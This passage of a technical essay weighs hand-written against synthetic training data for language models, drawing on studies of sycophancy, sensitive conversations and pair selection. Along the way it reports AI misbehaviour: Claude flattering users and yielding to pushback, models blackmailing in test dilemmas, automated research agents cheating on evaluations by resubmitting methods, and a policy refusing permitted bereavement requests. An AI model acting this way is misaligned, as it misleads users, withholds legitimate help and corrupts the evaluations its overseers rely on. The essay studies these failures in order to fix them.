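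Users' one-sided accounts are probably a larger part of the problem. Claude often agreed that the other person was in the wrong when it had only the user's version of events. It also helped people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they asked it to. Anthropic cites both causes, explaining that Claude's training makes it helpful and empathetic, and that staying neutral is harder when a user objects and Claude has heard only one side.

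### Synthetic scenarios and a model as grader

The pushback finding still helped Anthropic create difficult training examples. Anthropic identified the kinds of pushback that drew sycophantic responses, such as criticizing Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail, and used them to build synthetic scenarios about relationships. Claude wrote two responses to each scenario, and a separate instance of Claude graded how well they followed *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude. Anthropic doesn't say how it used the grades in training, but presumably training favoured the higher-graded response.

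Anthropic reports no hand-written responses, and it may not have needed any because Claude already avoided sycophancy in about 75% of relationship conversations. If every scenario carried the same 25% risk of sycophancy, about 38% of pairs of independent responses would contain one sycophantic and one non-sycophantic response. Scenarios designed to provoke sycophancy could raise that share towards 50%. At the 2.9% sycophancy rate reported for health, the share would be only about 6%. The method would have failed on the bereaved user's request if Claude always refused.

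Using a written standard also avoids relying on users' preferences between responses, which might well have rewarded flattery. But the grader is itself a Claude model and could share the policy's faults. If it scores validation as empathy, training will reinforce the error.

### The stress test

Anthropic tested the new models on real guidance conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. Users had shared these conversations through the feedback button. Anthropic gave the new model part of each conversation as though it had written the earlier responses, a technique called prefilling. Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation, so a sycophantic start makes it harder for the model to respond frankly.

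On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6. Sycophancy also fell across the guidance domains overall, and Claude Mythos Preview improved too. In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had changed its answer when the user pushed back. Opus 4.7 said the texts weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

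Anthropic acknowledges that it can't say how much of the improvement came from the new data. Many other things changed between the models, and Anthropic did not report training a version without the relationship scenarios. The improvement in other domains might mean that training on these scenarios also reduced sycophancy elsewhere, or that some other change made the new models less sycophantic everywhere. Training the same model with and without the scenarios, with everything else unchanged, would help distinguish these explanations.

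The choice of test conversations may also have favoured the new models. If two models are equally sycophantic but fail on different conversations, a test built from the first model's failures will make the second look better. Anthropic says only that the failures came from "prior generations of models". If Opus 4.6 was among them, some of its disadvantage could come from this selection.

The test also doesn't measure how often the new models are sycophantic in ordinary use. If the rate halved there too, sycophancy would fall from 25% to 12.5% in relationship conversations, and from 9% to about 7.5% overall. But prefilling makes the test deliberately difficult, and people who send feedback may differ from other users. The Decoder reports that users in the disempowerment study initially rated the affected conversations positively, so a developer who collected only complaints would miss many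 of them.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the automated grading, and staff checked a small subset of the results on conversations that users had agreed to share. Anthropic does not report how often the model makes the opposite error to sycophancy, disagreeing with a user who is right. A model that objected to everything would score very well on a test of sycophancy alone.

### Sensitive conversations at OpenAI

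OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a comparable case, with measurements before and after an update to GPT-5. The update addressed severe mental health symptoms, self-harm and emotional reliance on the assistant. OpenAI chose these areas for their severity, though all three are rare. For instance, an estimated 0.01% of messages contained possible signs of psychosis or mania.

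OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses and had outside experts review its definitions. More than 170 clinicians contributed to the wider effort, and some of them wrote ideal responses to mental health prompts. The table shows how much the rate of undesired responses fell in recent use and in clinicians' reviews, and what share of responses passed an automated test.

| Area | Reduction in recent use | Reduction in clinicians' reviews | Automated test, before and after |
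|---|---|---|---|
| Severe mental health symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

The columns aren't directly comparable. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other columns compare it with the previous GPT-5. The automated tests also use conversations selected because they were likely to produce bad responses. Still, the clinicians' reviews provide a measured improvement judged by people with relevant expertise, which Anthropic's study lacks. The clinicians agreed with each other on only 71 to 77% of the responses, so some of the remaining problems may be a matter of professional opinion.

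The case doesn't show how much the clinicians' hand-written responses helped. OpenAI doesn't say whether it trained the model on them or used them as a standard for grading. It also expanded access to crisis hotlines and sent some sensitive conversations to safer models, and it doesn't report a comparison run without the clinicians' responses.

OpenAI later tested a different remedy, giving the model short summaries of safety-relevant context. On GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI's measure of safe responses improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and 39% in cases involving suicide and self-harm. Such summaries can supply facts about a particular user that no set of example responses could contain.

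## Deciding where to commission hand-written examples

Neither Anthropic's work on relationship advice nor OpenAI's work on sensitive conversations shows when hand-written responses are worth their price. A search for weak signal may well find fifty suspicious clusters. Good responses on difficult subjects are slow and expensive to write, so most of those clusters will need another remedy.

### Four questions, in order

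| Question | How to find out | What the answer means |
|---|---|---|
| Does the policy fail here, or is only the reward model unsure? | People read the policy's responses | If it doesn't fail, there is nothing for writers to fix |
| Do the guidelines settle what a good response is? | Several people grade the same responses separately | If not, someone has to decide before anyone writes |
| Does the policy sometimes give a good response? | Sample many responses to each failing prompt | If so, comparisons should be enough |
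| Can a model write a response that experts accept? | Experts review drafts without knowing who wrote them | If so, use synthetic examples with expert review |

Hand-written demonstrations are for the remaining cases, where the policy fails and never produces the right response on its own, the guidelines make clear what it should have done, and experts reject what other models write.

Reward models may disagree even where the responses are fine, as in the dream-interpretation example. Reading 100 responses is usually enough to tell, because if none of them is bad, the true failure rate is probably below 3%. If only the reward model is unsure, a stronger judge can take over its most uncertain comparisons, as DeepSeek-R1 did for Xu and colleagues. The readers should also check that the model caused the failures, because hand-written examples can't renew an expired credential or supply a fact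 that the assistant had no way of knowing.

Some readers will disagree about whether a response is a failure. If the guidelines don't say whether the assistant may imitate a bereaved user's dead parent, some writers will decline the request, others will grant it, and the policy will learn to do either. The person responsible for the assistant's behaviour has to settle this through discussion, not by collecting more data. The existing reward model is a poor substitute for that person's decision. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues describe Anthropic's attempts to stop Claude from taking harmful actions, such as blackmail, in fictional dilemmas. Selecting training responses by the reward model's scores worked less well than having a language model check that Claude had avoided the harmful action. They think the reward model was badly calibrated about how to behave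 in such situations.

Once the guidelines are clear, the developer can check whether the policy already produces some good responses. If it succeeds in 10% of its attempts at a prompt, about 18 in 100 pairs of responses will contain one good response and one bad one, and raters' preferences between them can teach the policy to succeed more often. The developer should measure this success rate on the prompts where the policy does poorly, not across the whole cluster.

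Having experts judge a model's drafts is the most expensive check, so the developer does it last. The developer gives a capable model the guidelines, asks for 50 drafts, mixes in some human-written responses, and has experts accept or reject each one. Suppose an expert charges $120 an hour, writes a response in 50 minutes and reviews one in 5. A hand-written response then costs $110, including a second expert's review. A draft costs almost nothing to generate, so an accepted one costs $10 divided by the acceptance rate, which is $20 if the experts accept half of the drafts and $250 if they accept 4%. Below an acceptance rate of about 9%, writing from scratch is cheaper. Many rejected drafts will need only ten minutes of editing, though, so the developer should count those separately before hiring writers.

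### Ranking the clusters

The questions match a cluster with a remedy but don't say which cluster to deal with first. A simple formula for that is

priority = traffic share × failure rate × harm per failure × expected share fixed ÷ cost.

The formula is an illustration and not an established method. Its first three factors give the harm that a cluster causes now. Here they are for three invented clusters, where a harm of 1 is an hour lost to a programming error:

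| Cluster | Conversations per 10,000 | Failure rate | Harm per failure | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code in a niche language | 500 | 2% | 1 | 10 |
| Bereavement | 10 | 40% | 20 | 80 |
| A common advice topic | 300 | 10% | 2 | 60 |

Bereavement ranks first even though it makes up only one conversation in a thousand. But the harm weight of 20 is a guess. If the developer halves it to 10, the total for bereavement falls to 40 and the advice topic moves ahead. The two tie at a weight of 15, and it would be hard to justify choosing 20 over 15.

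The failure rate is uncertain too. A random sample of 20,000 conversations should contain about 20 on bereavement. If 8 of those fail, the 95% interval for the true rate is roughly 22% to 61%, which puts the total harm between 44 and 123. A developer should work out the ranking with several plausible values and treat two clusters as tied if their order keeps changing.

Answering the four questions leads to a different remedy for each of the three clusters. For the niche language, good code passes its tests, and the policy writes such code 98% of the time. Programs can check its other attempts, so the developer needs neither writers nor raters. If the policy fails certain problems on every attempt, better documentation of the language may help more than examples.

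The policy already gives good advice nine times out of ten on the common topic, so the developer can repeat the method Anthropic used for relationship advice, with synthetic scenarios and a model as grader.

Suppose the policy writes good condolence letters and eulogies in the bereavement cluster, but in 300 attempts it always refuses to write a message in the voice of the person who died. Requests for such messages make up 40% of the cluster's conversations, and the developer has decided to grant them. Another model writes the messages when instructed, but experts accept only 2 of its 50 drafts because the rest read like greeting cards. These requests are the only part of the table that needs writers.

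The last two factors depend on the remedy. Suppose 100 hand-written responses cost $11,000 and fix half of the bereavement failures, work on the advice topic costs $2,000 and fixes 40% of its failures, and automatic tests for the niche language cost $1,000 and fix half. The harm prevented per $1,000 is then 3.6 for bereavement, 12 for advice and 5 for code, so bereavement now ranks last even though it causes the most harm. A developer with $14,000 should do all three, but one with $5,000 would get more from the cheaper remedies. Cheaper remedies will often come out ahead like this, because hand-written examples are the remedy for the hardest cases. A developer that thinks some harms are too serious to trade against wasted time should reserve money for them rather than give them a very large weight.

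### Which comparisons to buy

Where the policy sometimes succeeds, the developer still has to choose which pairs of responses to have judged. A natural choice is the pairs whose outcome the reward model predicts with the least certainty. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared this with other selection rules. For each prompt in UltraFeedback, they had responses from 30 open models. An ensemble of small heads on a frozen model estimated each response's reward and uncertainty, a selection rule picked two responses, and a language model judged which was better. They then used each resulting dataset to tune the same 8-billion-parameter policy by direct preference optimization and to train a separate reward model.

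One of the rules, InfoMax, picks the pair with the most uncertain outcome. Two new rules favor pairs with a large difference in quality instead. DRTS draws a plausible reward for every response from the ensemble's estimates, then pairs the response that drew the highest reward with the one that drew the lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one response could most plausibly be far better than the other. A fourth rule doesn't use the estimates and always pairs a response from a large Qwen model with one from a tiny Qwen model. The table shows the gain in the policy's average score on four benchmarks and in the reward model's score on RewardBench 2, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

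| Selection rule | Gain for the policy | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain outcome (InfoMax) | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Large quality gap (DRTS) | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Large quality gap (DeltaUCB) | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Large model against tiny model | 0.137 | 0.100 |

For tuning the policy, uncertain pairs worked worse than random ones, and pairs with a large gap worked much better than either. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB improved the policy more than training on 60,000 random pairs. For the reward model, results from uncertain and random pairs differed by less than 0.02, the threshold the researchers treat as meaningful.

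About half of the policy's gain with the large-gap rules came from AlpacaEval 2, which a language model scores, but the rules also beat random selection on the other three benchmarks combined. The advantage depends partly on the training method, since random pairs did very well with two alternatives to direct preference optimization once there were enough of them. The result also seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding that a policy learned least from prompts with widely varying responses. The two studies built their pairs differently, and nobody has tested which difference matters.

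A developer can still use uncertainty to find gaps, because Melikidze and colleagues studied how to choose between responses to a given prompt and left the choice of prompts to future work. Their result suggests that once a developer has found a weak prompt, the most useful pair is a clearly good response and a clearly bad one. For the bereaved user, that means a good birthday message and a refusal, rather than two messages that nobody can rank.

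*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) looks only at training reward models and reaches a more moderate conclusion. It starts from the sum over comparisons behind the Bayesian linear head and keeps the weights p(1 − p) that *RewardUQ* leaves out. Its method selects the batch of pairs that maximizes the determinant of the resulting matrix. Suppose there are two features, length and imitation of a particular person. Two pairs that differ only in length give a determinant of zero, because they carry no information about imitation. If one pair differs by one unit in length and the other by one unit in imitation, the determinant is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.06, when the reward model predicts a 50% chance of either response winning in each pair. It falls to about 0.002 when the model predicts a 95% chance for one response in each pair. The method therefore favours varied pairs whose outcome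 isn't obvious.

The study compared a rule for selecting pairs with other rules on two datasets and three language models. It beat selecting the pairs closest to an even split and selecting those with the largest predicted difference. Small batches with frequent retraining worked best. An existing reward model stood in for the human raters and also graded the results, so the study doesn't show how people would cope with the selected pairs.

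The two studies seem to disagree about pairs with large gaps. One reason may be that DRTS and DeltaUCB account for uncertainty and so keep exploring, while the rule that lost in the study by Shen and colleagues looks only at predicted scores. Pairing a large model with a tiny one produces large gaps but little variety, and it was by far the worst rule for the reward model in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. A developer who wants to improve the policy directly should probably commission pairs with large gaps, while one who wants a better reward model should care more about variety. Both studies found that choosing pairs only because their outcome is uncertain worked poorly.

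### Writing first, comparing afterwards

A developer who needs both demonstrations and comparisons should usually start with the demonstrations. The clearest argument for this comes from robotics. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) describes DemPref, an algorithm that learns what a person wants a robot to do. It assumes that the reward for a movement is ω·Φ, where Φ lists features such as speed and distance from an obstacle, and ω contains the unknown weights the person gives them.

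The person first demonstrates the task. DemPref then updates its belief about the weights:

b(ω) ∝ P(ω) · exp(β ω·ΣΦ).

The sum runs over the demonstrations, so weights that give them a high reward become more probable. The constant β sets how much to trust the demonstrations. Next, DemPref shows the person pairs of movements and asks which movement in each pair is better. It picks each pair to maximise the expected information gain. If an ensemble replaces the belief, this gain is the disagreement in bits from the earlier example of five reward models. The rule favours questions where the algorithm can't predict the answer but the person can answer easily.

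Bıyık and colleagues prove that collecting the demonstrations first yields at least as much information as collecting them last. A demonstration is equally informative whenever it comes, but the algorithm can choose better questions once it has the demonstrations. They also prove that the algorithm should stop when every remaining question would cost more than its information is worth. If a comparison costs the equivalent of 0.05 bits, DemPref would select the birthday message and the refusal, where the five models' disagreement was 0.25 bits. It would skip the cooking answers (0.003 bits) and the condolence letters (0.001 bits). The difficulty in practice is deciding how much a bit is worth in dollars.

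One demonstration and 10 comparisons taught the algorithm as much as 30 comparisons alone in a driving simulation, 35 with a simulated lunar lander and 20 with a simulated robot arm. For the simulated arm, three demonstrations gave a worse result than one, which the researchers attributed to the difficulty of demonstrating that task well. In a study with a real arm, 15 people preferred the robot that had learned from one demonstration and 15 comparisons to the one that had learned from five demonstrations. The robot that learned only from demonstrations sometimes avoided the obstacle so strongly that it never reached for its goal. Similarly, a policy that learned only from hand-written birthday messages could give too much weight to their brevity.

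A robot arm with three known features is very different from a language model. The proof also assumes the developer already has demonstrations, and the stopping rule assigns a cost only to the questions. DemPref therefore supports writing examples before collecting comparisons, and starting with a few good ones, but it can't establish that a demonstration is worth $110.

### Human and model authors

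When OpenAI built InstructGPT in 2022, people had to write the demonstrations because no available model could write them well enough. A year later, LIMA fine-tuned a large model on only 1,000 carefully selected examples and got good general behaviour, which made small, high-quality sets popular. Models can now write most demonstrations well enough to be an alternative to human authors, so a developer has to work out what a human author would add.

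For ordinary preference data, human annotators seem to add little for the price. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared human and synthetic comparisons at equal dollar budgets, whereas earlier studies had mostly used equal numbers of examples. Synthetic comparisons achieved high win rates for $200 to $400. Human comparisons caught up on helpfulness only at budgets about a hundred times larger, in the tens of thousands of dollars, and didn't catch up on summarization at any budget tested. Human data also varied in quality, with one widely used dataset doing much worse than another. However, these are common tasks that models handle well, which might not be true of tasks in a coverage gap.

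People may be more useful for writing prompts than for writing responses. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025) found that instructions written by people, paired with responses from open models, made better training data than instructions written by models. Real requests contain details and confusions that a model may not think of, such as a user pasting in his mother's texts without quite saying that she has died.

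Anthropic's work on Claude's harmful actions shows that the way a model writes training examples can greatly change their effect. The untreated model misbehaved in 22% of tests. Kutasov and colleagues first trained it on about 10,000 model-written transcripts in which Claude had resisted a similar temptation, which reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions that encouraged Claude to think about its values, and removed the instructions before training. These responses were more likely to explain why Claude was refusing, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%.

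An even smaller dataset worked as well and carried over better to other situations. In each example, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. Claude wrote the scenario, revised it, drafted a response, and then rewrote the response to fit the relevant part of its constitution. Leaving out the final rewrite raised the misbehaviour rate from about 1% to 19%, while leaving out the scenario revision raised it only to 2%. The main author was Claude Sonnet 4, the model the researchers were training. So a model's first drafts can be a poor guide to what it can write with good instructions and a chance to revise, and experts should judge the revised versions. But Claude already behaved well in most of the tests, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can write a kind of response it never gives. It also had no human-written examples for comparison.

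Some systems now also automate the choice of examples. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) reports that an automated agent reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak with minimal human help. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), gave Claude Sonnet 5 about 60 hours to create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best of more than 50 attempts used about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets. That attempt closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit of ten kinds of failure, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full training. The agent was optimizing for that audit, so 65% probably overstates the improvement elsewhere.

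The same study asked 28 safety researchers for ideas for fixing seven of these failures in smaller models, and the best method from the automated researchers beat the best human idea every time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because each person submitted an idea without seeing any results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The study also compared research ideas, not written responses. More importantly for coverage gaps, the agents need a benchmark for the failure they are supposed to fix. Someone would first have to write a benchmark for messages from dead parents, and most of that work is deciding what counts as a good message.

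Reviewers' approval of model-written drafts may also be unreliable. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that training pushes an AI system's mistakes towards those that human reviewers are least likely to notice, and that shared weights and data make its mistakes more alike than people's. The argument concerns alignment research done by AI systems, but it plausibly applies to training examples too. The blind spots of 50 different writers will partly cancel out, but if one model writes all 50 responses, they may all contain the same subtle fault, and the policy will learn it. The developer can check for this by having experts write their own responses to a few of the prompts before they see the drafts, then comparing the two sets.

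No experiment seems to have bought hand-written responses for one specific gap and compared them with reviewed synthetic examples at the same total price. That comparison would settle more of this question. Until someone runs it, the evidence favours having models write the drafts and spending the budget for people on guidelines, realistic prompts and review. Hand-written examples are then for the gaps where experts keep rejecting the models' drafts.

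### Briefing writers without copying conversations

The diagnosis often starts from private conversations, but the writers don't need to see them. They need to know what kind of situation to write about, what the policy does now and what it should do. A developer can take the situation from a cluster description that has passed the privacy checks, and can show how the policy fails using its responses to invented prompts. Changing the name in a real conversation isn't enough to protect privacy, because an unusual combination of details can identify someone, so the person who writes the brief should work from the description alone.

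For the bereaved user, a brief might contain the following:

- Situation: someone asks for a message in the voice of a relative who has died, and supplies a few samples of the relative's writing. Invent the people, the samples and the occasion.
- Current behaviour: the assistant refuses and lists bereavement services.
- Wanted behaviour: a short message that draws on the samples, then a sentence in the assistant's own voice that acknowledges the loss and doesn't pretend the relative is speaking.
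- Things to vary: the relationship, the time since the death, the occasion, the tone, the user's faith, and whether the user mentions the death directly or only implies it.
- Nearby cases: a request for a message from a mother who is travelling, where a condolence would be absurd, and a request for a message that the user plans to pass off as genuine, which the assistant should decline.

The set needs nearby cases because examples of grieving users alone could teach the policy to console everyone who mentions a parent. Varying the examples also keeps the policy from copying incidental features, such as message length. A response can include a brief reason where it suits the situation, since Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude learned more from reasons than from correct actions alone. But a grieving user doesn't want an essay on the ethics of imitation, so writers may have to put most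 of the reasoning into other examples, like one where a user asks whether such messages are a good idea.

It makes sense to order 20 responses before 100 so that two experts can review them against the guidelines. Their objections will often show that the brief was unclear. Each accepted response also provides a comparison with the policy's current refusal at almost no extra cost.

### Testing the purchase

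Failures may become rarer after the writers finish even if the choice of topic made no difference. Good writing on any topic might have helped, or comparisons might have done as much for the same money. To find out, the developer can train four versions of the policy from the same starting point. One gets no new data, and the others each get $11,000 worth of one kind: hand-written responses for the gap, hand-written responses on randomly chosen topics, or comparisons on prompts from the gap. At $1 to $10 each, $11,000 buys 1,100 to 11,000 human comparisons.

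All four versions then respond to a held-out set of, say, 200 prompts from the gap. Different writers should produce these prompts, and the developer should set them aside before training. Experts grade the responses against the guidelines without knowing which version wrote them. The developer shouldn't use its existing reward model as the grader, because the whole exercise began with doubts about its scores in this area. The results might look like this:

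| New training data | Failures on bereavement prompts | Failures on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 5% |
| Hand-written, for the gap | 22% | 5% |
| Hand-written, random topics | 36% | 5% |
| Comparisons, for the gap | 33% | 5% |

The diagnosis helped in this case, because the same amount of writing on random topics did much less. Hand-written responses also beat comparisons by 11 points. With 200 prompts, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about 2 to 20 points. With 50 prompts, it would run from −6 to 28, and the developer couldn't be sure that the writers had done better. If the random topics had helped just as much, the developer would do better to drop the diagnosis and improve its writing in general. If comparisons had matched the hand-written responses, that would imply the policy could already produce good responses.

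The held-out prompts should include some that look quite different from the training examples. When Anthropic trained Claude on dilemmas similar to those in a test, Claude's test results improved but its behaviour in a broader held-out audit did not. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes a problem harder to detect without doing much to remove it. For bereavement, the set could include a conversation in which a user asks for a recipe rewritten the way his grandmother would have told it, and mentions only later that she has died.

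Developers use the ordinary prompts to check for damage. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that lowered a model's score on tests of knowledge, mathematics or following instructions so far that the whole 95% interval lay below the original score. A rule like this catches large losses but misses small ones, especially when the test is short, and it doesn't detect changes in manner. Developers should therefore add the nearby cases from the brief, such as the mother who is travelling, and read a sample of everyday responses for misplaced sympathy.

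Repeated testing can also mislead. In the same study, monitors caught the automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping it would score higher by chance. A developer who tests ten versions of a dataset and reports the best result unintentionally makes the same error. Keeping a second set of prompts for a single final test avoids this.

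The developer can also buy the responses in batches and stop when another batch is no longer worth its cost, much as DemPref does with its questions. Each percentage point of failure on bereavement accounts for 2 units of harm per 10,000 conversations. If the first 50 responses cost $5,500 and reduce failures from 40% to 25%, they prevent 30 units, or about 5.5 per $1,000. If the next 50 cost the same but reduce failures only to 22%, they prevent about 1.1 per $1,000. Tests for the niche programming language would prevent 5 per $1,000, so the second half of the bereavement budget would have prevented more harm there.
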